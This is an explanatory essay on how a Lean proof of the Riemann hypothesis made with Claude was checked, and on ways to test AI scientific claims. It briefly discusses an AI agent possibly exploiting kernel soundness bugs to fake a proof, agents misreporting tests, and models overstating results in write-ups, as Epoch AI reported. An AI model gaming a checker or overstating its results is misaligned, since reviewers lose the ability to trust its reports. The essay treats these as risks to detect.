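Buzzard uses two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a statement can go wrong. The claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement can be written down without being proved. A failure to find a proof would expose this mistake, but not one that made the statement too easy to prove.

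Checking a formal statement can take a lot of reading. Buzzard's example is a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib and took two lines. In *Riemann zeta*, Loeffler (2023) announced that he had formalized the extension of the zeta function to complex numbers in about 800 lines. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the definitions in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which appeared 16 months before the proof.

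In words, Mathlib's statement is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Without the exception for negative even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement clause by clause.

Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not include the clause excluding 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and with this convention the construction gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. Buzzard and the number theorist Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger of not excluding 1. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Because the value isn't 0, the two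 versions are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

Fukui calls the people who wrote and checked this definition the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem. They fixed the statement before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not adjust it to make it easier to prove.

This protection is weaker for the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib defines the functions, but Alpöge wrote the three statements about their zeros himself, so readers have to judge whether he chose the right ones. Fukui argues that a statement written by the author of its proof deserves more scrutiny.

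Two of the statements cover only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1, and both would be false if they included a real part of 0. One covers the series 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, which leaves out the even numbers and equals (1 − 1/2^s) × ζ(s). The first factor is zero whenever 2^s = 1, which happens at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with a real part of 0. Excluding these points is legitimate because the hypothesis has never been about them. The other statement, for primitive characters, leaves out series built from simpler ones in this way, but some of the functions it does cover are zero at s = 0.

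Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can also read a statement that doesn't use it. Sutherland linked the new theorem to formal proofs that the hypothesis is equivalent to certain statements of ordinary arithmetic. One is Robin's inequality, that the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln ln n, where γ is about 0.5772. The inequality just fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. It holds at 10,080, where the sum is 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878.

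### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

Dozens of people compiled the archive. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the first reactions, lists Simon DeDeo among the earliest, after Sutherland. Compiling Lean code can run other programs, so other volunteers repeated the build in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. They obtained the same exported proof as the first build. The export is a file of about 62 gigabytes that lists every definition and step of the proof but contains no executable code. The separate kernels read this file, so malicious code in the archive could not interfere with them.

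Code can compile without proving the intended theorem. If the archive's 17 million lines gave the name of the zeta function to a function with no zeros, the code would still compile and every kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would be meaningless. Sutherland therefore checked that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. Volunteers also wrote a separate "challenge" file, which imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems without proofs. A program called Comparator tested whether the archive's theorems, including all the definitions they depend on, matched those in the challenge file, and whether their proofs used only Lean's three standard axioms. The comparison tool in con-leche also did the first test, using different code. Both programs found that the theorems matched.

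Comparator then passes the proof to the kernels, which took much longer. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, that kernel had accepted every file separately, but on the morning of 22 November its run over the full export was still unfinished, as was the kernel stage of Comparator's run on the main proof. Buzzard had said that he was waiting for Comparator, so the certificate was slightly early by the strictest reading of his test. But the evidence was already very strong. A full Comparator run had succeeded for the version that derives Robin's inequality, and no program had rejected anything.

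### Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Until 2026 this question would have seemed far-fetched. A soundness bug is a mistake that makes a kernel accept a proof of something false, and a single one could be enough to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Lean's users had found very few of these bugs, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Then AI models became very good at finding them, and within a short time researchers discovered several in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published reports on the kernel's bugs on 1 and 24 August.

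Some people worried that an AI agent, asked for a difficult proof, might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

The usual protection was to check a proof with several kernels, in the hope that they would not share a bug. Breitner wanted a kernel with a formal proof that it could never accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean but had not finished it. In July, Breitner began experimenting with Claude on another approach, which eventually led to con-leche, a kernel written in Lean itself. Claude wrote both the program and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision.

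The proof interprets everything in Lean as a set, with a proof of a statement as a member of that statement's set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, this interpretation works for all of them, so none of them can be a proof of a false statement. Hales had cited Werner's translation between set theory and this kind of logic as a reason to trust Lean. Werner's result is about the logic and doesn't rule out programming mistakes in a kernel, while con-leche's proof rules out such mistakes in its own code.

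*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the assumptions that remain. Set theory has to be free of contradictions. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty argument through. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust, and proved that con-ron follows the same algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in the Rust compiler as well.

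### How independent were the checks?

Claude helped write the proof and also wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Physics experiments can agree and still be wrong if they rely on the same theoretical handbook, and a system that checks its own work raises a similar concern.

| Kernel | Who wrote it | Formal proof that it is sound, at the time of the check |
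|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers | none |
| nanoda | an outside contributor | none |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | in progress |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner | yes |
| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche, supervised by Breitner | yes, through con-leche |

The best protection comes from the first three kernels, which predate the proof. For the theorem to be false, the proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, so the two might share a design mistake, but nanoda is a separate program in another language. The proof would also have to get past con-leche and con-ron, and no one knows a way to make either accept a false theorem.

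Another worry is that Claude Code might have misreported a test. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs, a digital fingerprint of each file and the commands for repeating the checks. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on a machine with 64 threads. Anyone who distrusts Claude Code can run it without an AI agent. Many people rebuilt the proof and obtained the same export, so a false report by one agent would have stood out.

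### A shorter proof and the first guides

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a shorter proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, well under a fifth the size of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

The smaller size made complete checks much easier. On 26 November Rubinstein ran Comparator in its strictest mode on the compact edition. After five hours, six kernels had accepted the proof, including both verified ones and a version of Lean's own kernel that guards against memory errors. Rubinstein's computers did not allow a sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

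The file containing the statements is identical to the original, but the shorter proof uses a newer version of Mathlib. Sutherland found differences in some underlying definitions and had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland's theorems about the effect of each clause compile under both versions, which is good but incomplete evidence that nothing important changed.

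Nobody can yet read the argument from beginning to end in ordinary mathematical language. A guide that Rubinstein wrote with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. That inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which the guide proves. They are true if the Lean proof is right, but a reader who wants to know why the main inequality holds still has to go to the code.

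Three days after the certificate, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an online collaboration open to anyone. One of its goals is a human-readable proof. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why it is true. He argues that someone has to close this gap before mathematicians can use the ideas on other problems. He adds that universities and journals give little credit for writing guides to other people's proofs.

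### Masullo's draft and the Clay prize

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, and Vakil had planned to wait another year. The number theorist Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, had spent months reading it. Within about eight hours, Torres reports, readers had told Vakil of problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

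Frank Calegari, another number theorist, thought Vakil made a mistake by posting the draft, because it looked like an endorsement and encouraged newspapers to describe a race between people and machines. Writing as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, he doubted that the proof would work, though he had never met Masullo and could be wrong. He put little weight on the errors AI models had reported, because the models often make easily fixed problems sound serious. Masullo's draft has no formal version, so experts will have to settle these questions by reading it, as they would have with any proof fifty years ago.

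The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Fukui, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards these prizes. Alpöge's archive is not a journal article. Fukui considers the rules out of date for problems whose statement people can agree on in advance, since nobody needs two years to see whether a proof is correct. The wait could still help decide who deserves credit, since a kernel checks only the proof. Alpöge says that Claude had the decisive idea, and other people will do most of the rewriting and explaining.

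### Accepting a theorem before understanding it

Quanta Magazine predicted on 20 November that mathematicians would probably accept the result before anyone fully understood it, if the code passed its checks. Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In his view, Conrad's objection comes from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf, though he later conceded that this gave Alpöge too little credit.

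A reader replied to Calegari's post that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians use it. The comparison holds for a single reader, who has to rely on others in both cases. But somebody had understood each article in the classification when they wrote it, whereas nobody had read large parts of the Riemann proof when the community certified it. The chain of experts that Hardwig described ends here with a file and the programs that check it, rather than with people who hold the evidence.

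In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede conclude that the 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code are not yet a proof, which they define as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. Their definition is close to what Tymoczko said about the four-colour theorem, and like his argument it does not question whether the theorem is true. It also implies that something can become a proof as people learn to read it. Hales, by contrast, wrote in October that he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that measure the Lean proof is worth as much as a readable one, and perhaps more. Thurston would have agreed with De Toffoli and Duede that mathematicians are looking for understanding.

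Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three results of 20 November by how thoroughly people had digested them. He put the Euler result first because it came with a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes result with no outside force was second, since its strategy was clear but its paper needed more work. The Riemann hypothesis result was last. He expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author they could ask.

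The attention the proof received also depended on who released it. Fukui, a psychiatrist without a university post in mathematics, points out that a kernel would have given the same result on the same files from an unknown author. He is less sure that dozens of people would have lent their computers to check them by the next morning.

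## AI-generated claims outside mathematics, 2025 and 2026

Programs could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because the files contained everything they needed. No program can confirm a hurricane forecast or the discovery of a particle this way, because part of the evidence lies outside any file. Scientists need other ways to test an AI system's claims about the world.

### Forecasts

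Weather forecasts are among the easiest of these claims to test. A forecast gives a position for the centre of a storm several days ahead, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Measuring this error doesn't require understanding how the forecast was made.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model is on average as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, and the centre ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. Its errors in predicting storms' paths were smaller, by up to 30% at five days, and it predicted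 their strength about as well. The official forecasts were hard to beat because the centre's forecasters already had AI models among their tools.

A record like this shows how large the errors usually are, but not whether tomorrow's forecast is right. Successive forecasts for the same storm also tend to be wrong together, so part of one season provides far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The method also needs frequent claims that can soon be checked against what happens. A team that announces a new particle makes a single claim, and there will be no date on which everyone can see whether it was right.

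### Questions with known answers

Scientists can also ask an AI system questions that they have already answered themselves. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in areas of theoretical physics from fluid flow to gravitation. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Contributors often adapted a problem from one of their recent papers so that it had a different answer.

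One problem is to find the Page time of a black hole, roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper had studied a similar black hole in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. An agent has to find the paper or know its method, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. The adaptation took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

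Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, which makes formulas hard for a program to grade. Chandra and colleagues therefore supplied values for the quantities in each formula and asked for numbers that an agent could not easily guess. They ran five agents on all the problems, once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Correct out of 50, with web search | Correct out of 50, without |
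|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost less than three dollars per problem. With web search, it missed only one problem, which was to find the differential equation behind a given curve. None of the agents found that equation. Without web search, it missed three more and wrongly declared two of those impossible.

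Each agent attempted each set only once, so the scores are uncertain. An agent that solves 89% of such problems in the long run would still have a small chance of solving 49 out of 50. Some problems were also linked, so one mistake could affect several answers. GLM scored worse with web search largely because it made a sign error early in one such series and carried it through the rest.

At first GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several other problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with the agent's. People had rechecked the solutions because the answers disagreed. If an expert and an agent had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is an arbitrary-looking number, but some contributors had used AI tools to solve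 their own problems, which makes it more likely.

The score is good evidence about calculations like these, which extend a known method to a new case, but weaker evidence about the rest of research. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at switching to a simpler one that is just as interesting. The researchers acknowledge that they have not measured this.

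### Recalculating by another route

There is no known answer to compare a new result against, but other researchers can try to reach it in a different way. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport in an Interacting Disordered Quantum Chain* (Scardicchio and Sondhi, 2026) does this for part of a human-written proof and recommends the same approach for AI-written proofs.

The proof concerns whether disorder can stop heat from spreading. In 1958 Philip Anderson found that disorder can trap quantum particles that do not interact. Physicists still disagree about whether it can also trap particles that interact, an effect called many-body localization. John Imbrie published a proof for a chain of spins, which behave like tiny magnets, but it relied on an assumption about the energy levels. In 2019 a numerical study challenged the existence of the effect. Imbrie tried to explain his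 proof to a group of physicists that year, but their methods were too different from his for them to convince themselves that it settled the question.

In 2024 Wojciech De Roeck and three colleagues proved a weaker result. They showed that a disordered chain contains rare insulating stretches, and that the probability of such a stretch falls no faster than exponentially with its length. A long chain therefore contains enough of them to prevent normal heat conduction.

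The proof removes, one step at a time, the effects that flip spins. A step fails if a flip is too strong compared with the energy change it causes, a situation physicists call a resonance. Scardicchio and Sondhi wrote a program that carries out similar steps on chains of up to 32 spins with random energies, and counted the chains in which no step failed.

A reader can work out the first step by hand. Flipping one spin changes the energy by twice a sum of three random numbers between −1 and 1. If t is the strength of the flip, a resonance occurs when the sum is within t/2 of zero, which has a probability of 3t/8 for small t. The neighbouring spins can combine the three numbers in four ways, so the failure rate is 4 × 3t/8, or 3t/2 per spin. With t = 0.03, the rate is 0.045, and a chain of 32 spins survives the first step with a probability of about e^(−0.045 × 32), or 24%.

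In the simulations, the later steps added much less. The total failure rate was about 0.065 per spin, which leaves a 13% chance that the chain survives every step. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees a chance of at least about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The simulations support the proof's central idea and show that its estimate is very cautious.

The proof limits how strongly the remaining terms can connect distant spins. In one comparison, the simulated terms agreed with this limit at the start but exceeded it by a factor of 59 or 470 at the next step, depending on how the quantities in the two calculations are matched. Scardicchio and Sondhi think the most likely reason is that their steps do not correspond one to one with those of the proof, but they say the reason is "not entirely clear". Their program also skips one of the proof's two conditions. They wrote it with considerable help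 from Claude and have offered the code to anyone who wants to check or replace it.

For AI-written proofs about physics, they suggest testing whether the formal statement matches the physical claim, then checking enough key steps by familiar methods to understand what the proof does. This takes time even when authors are willing to explain their work. De Roeck and François Huveneers spent most of a week in Oxford in 2024 explaining their proof to specialists, two years before the numerical check appeared.

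### Analysing public data

Several particle physics collaborations have released their data, so physicists can give it to AI agents. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, used data from CMS and from ALEPH and DELPHI, two experiments at an earlier CERN collider. Their system starts from a short instruction, for example to measure how often electron–positron collisions produce a Z boson that decays into quarks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 choose the events, estimate the background and the uncertainties, and write the report. Other agents review each phase before the next can begin. People oversee the work mainly at one point, when they decide whether to let the agents see the hidden data.

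In *Agentic AI – Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), by contrast, a physicist gave the agent detailed feedback after each attempt at a measurement. This takes more of the physicist's time, but the physicist may notice different mistakes.

Moreno and colleagues examined two of their system's results more closely. One was a measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into tau particles, which CMS had already studied. The other was the first Lund plane measurement from this type of collision. The Lund plane is a diagram of how a quark radiates other particles. The researchers present the analyses mainly to demonstrate what the agents can do, and say that experts must check any such result before it counts as science.

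Reproducing a published result is weaker evidence of reliability for an AI agent than for a new detector. The agents could consult published papers, and the model may have learned from others during training, so they may know the expected answer even when the data are hidden. The Lund plane result avoids this problem because there was no earlier measurement to copy, but that also meant there was none to compare it with. A new analysis of old data, like the outside analyses of LIGO's recordings, also cannot reveal a fault in the detector.

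These agents leave their code and a running log, so a physicist can repeat the whole analysis or change one choice and see how that affects the result. This is one advantage they have over a large collaboration, whose members make many judgement calls that nobody writes down.

### Reports that overstate results

According to Moreno and colleagues, an expert who skims one of the system's reports usually cannot tell it from the work of a junior graduate student. But two other tests of AI research showed that a good report is poor evidence that the result is good.

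Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent one developed by people. Epoch AI reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could tell because it knew the human method's gain, but readers of a report on an open question would have no such comparison. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, and tests with known answers lose their value once the answers become public.

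Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering and produced working code, but those researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers may have favoured their own approaches.

AI systems may also be poor judges of which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton assembled 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experts' judgements of which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers estimated that people would agree with the experts 77% of the time, and the best model agreed 60% of the time. A model that guessed would score at least this high about 4% of the time, so with several models in the test, one could have reached this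 score by luck. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The results are consistent with none of the models having this ability, even though GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, had solved 49 of the 50 physics problems.

People cannot easily make up for this by checking everything themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress in several areas of optimization and physical science. They estimate that reviewing a few weeks of the agents' output would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but that is weak evidence about the rest unless that part was typical. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

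### Two checkers with the same blind spots

One response is to have AI systems check one another, as Moreno and colleagues' agents do. This helps less if the checkers miss the same errors.

Suppose a collection of reports contains 1,000 errors and two checkers each miss 10% of them. The first misses 100. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of these, and 10 errors (1%) get past both. If both checkers miss the same errors, all 100 (10%) get through.

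Most pairs of checkers will fall in between. Suppose that neither checker can detect 50 of the 1,000 errors, and that each also misses 50 of the other 950 at random. Each still misses 10%. Both will miss the 50 undetectable errors and, on average, two or three of the others, so about 5.3% get through. A third checker of the same kind would reduce this only to about 5%, and adding more could not bring it below 5%.

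A worse second checker with different weaknesses would help more than a better one with the same weaknesses. If a physicist misses 30% of errors, independently of the first checker, only 30 of the first checker's 100 misses get through, or 3% of all errors. In the system of Moreno and colleagues, the agents that did the work and those that reviewed it all ran on the same model, so they are likely to miss the same errors.

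Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, measured how often AI graders accept flawed work. Their contest in number theory drew 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. Three AI models graded the work, and experts gave their own verdicts. In 7.1% of the AI verdicts on proofs, the grader accepted work that the experts had judged incomplete or seriously flawed. For code the figure was 23.6%.

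Sorani and colleagues then had one agent summarize the written proof without seeing the code, another summarize the code without seeing the proof, and a third compare the summaries. With these summaries, the AI graders wrongly accepted 11.7% of the code and 4.9% of the proofs. But they rejected more correct proofs, and their agreement with the experts on proofs fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%. The experts also read AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex, so this agreement may come partly from shared sources.

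### Planting signals to measure what a system misses

Counting the errors a grader misses requires someone to know where the errors are. Physicists secretly added a signal to LIGO's data to test whether people would find it. Researchers can easily repeat this kind of test hundreds of times with an AI grader to measure how often it misses errors.

Suppose an agent searches telescope data for brief flashes. Someone outside the project adds 200 artificial flashes at random times, 100 strong and 100 weak, and keeps the list secret. The agent finds 97 of the strong ones and 83 of the weak ones, so it misses 3% of the strong flashes, 17% of the weak ones and 10% overall. With this many flashes, the true overall miss rate is probably between 6% and 15%. If the agent also finds 83 genuine weak flashes, there were probably about 100 in the data.

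That estimate assumes the agent reports no false alarms, which the tester can check with stretches of data known to contain no flashes. If the agent reports nothing in 300 empty stretches, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. In a search of 10,000 stretches, however, a rate just below 1% would produce nearly 100 false alarms, about as many as there are real weak flashes. Testing a large-scale search system therefore takes far more empty stretches than planted signals.

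The same 200 flashes can show whether two agents share blind spots. If a second agent also misses 20, and its misses are independent of the first agent's, about two flashes should get past both. If 12 get past both, that is 6% of the flashes, six times as many as expected by chance.

Planted signals can also test whether an agent is copying a known answer. A physicist could add simulated Higgs decays to the public CMS data until the signal is several times as strong as the published one. An agent that still reports the published strength has relied on the literature rather than the data.

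The main weakness of the method is that people plant only signals they have thought of. The LIGO organisers also made mistakes in constructing their signal, and an AI system might learn to recognise such mistakes instead of the signals themselves. A system that misses few planted signals might therefore still miss an unexpected one.

### Who answers for an opaque system?

Even a system with an excellent record raises a philosophical difficulty. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view, going back to Hardwig, that scientists who depend on one another's work have to trust one another. Trust in this sense is more than reliance. We can rely on a clock, but it cannot betray our trust, because only a person can take responsibility. Scientists who use an instrument they do not understand are trusting its designers, who do understand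 it and can answer for it.

Koskinen argues that for many AI systems there is no such person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "essentially epistemically opaque" if people could never know everything relevant about how it works. The calculations of a large neural network are too fast and complex for anyone, including its developers, to follow. The chain of trust then ends at something that cannot be trusted in the way this view of science requires.

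One of her examples is a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but might miss a subtler error, and nobody could inspect the system's reasoning to find it.

Some philosophers think scientists may rely on an opaque system if tests show it is reliable. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. Other philosophers treat a scientist and an instrument as a single extended agent. She replies that the scientist would then have to answer for a process that no one can follow.

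Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that she asks for too much understanding. Parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does, though they cannot follow what happens in the child's brain. Scientists cannot fully observe their own thinking either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, they could not be responsible even for their own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough for developers to design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures.

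Koskinen answered in 2024 that scientists can make public everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, while tools that explain an AI system's output after the fact cannot do this. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replied with the example of a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. She can point to plaques in the scan and cite her training and record, but she cannot list every factor that influenced her diagnosis. An AI system with good explanation tools could offer similar reasons. Peters also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so scientists could trust AI-based work somewhat less than work done entirely by people.

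*Of opaque oracles*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, answers Koskinen with the case of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. On this account, nobody has to understand the program if tests have shown that it is reliable for a given use and the testers are trustworthy. This seems the strongest reply, because it makes clear who is responsible and for what. The hurricane forecasters can likewise be held accountable for the record of errors, even though they can't explain individual forecasts.

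The reply depends on people using a system only for what the tests covered. Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that scientists mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value in further modelling and do experiments much later. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, sees a similar danger in AI tools that evaluate research, because scientists have often used signs of credibility for purposes they did not suit. An AI grader that performs well on number theory, for instance, may judge physics papers badly.

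Koskinen's argument applies when an AI system's output is itself the evidence, like a protein structure or the label on an image. She does not object to systems that only suggest ideas, as long as scientists justify those ideas separately. The agents that analysed the particle-physics data are an intermediate case. Nobody can follow the model's calculations, but it writes ordinary code that physicists can read and run. A physicist who has checked the code can take responsibility for the result, but nobody can if only other copies of the same model reviewed the code.
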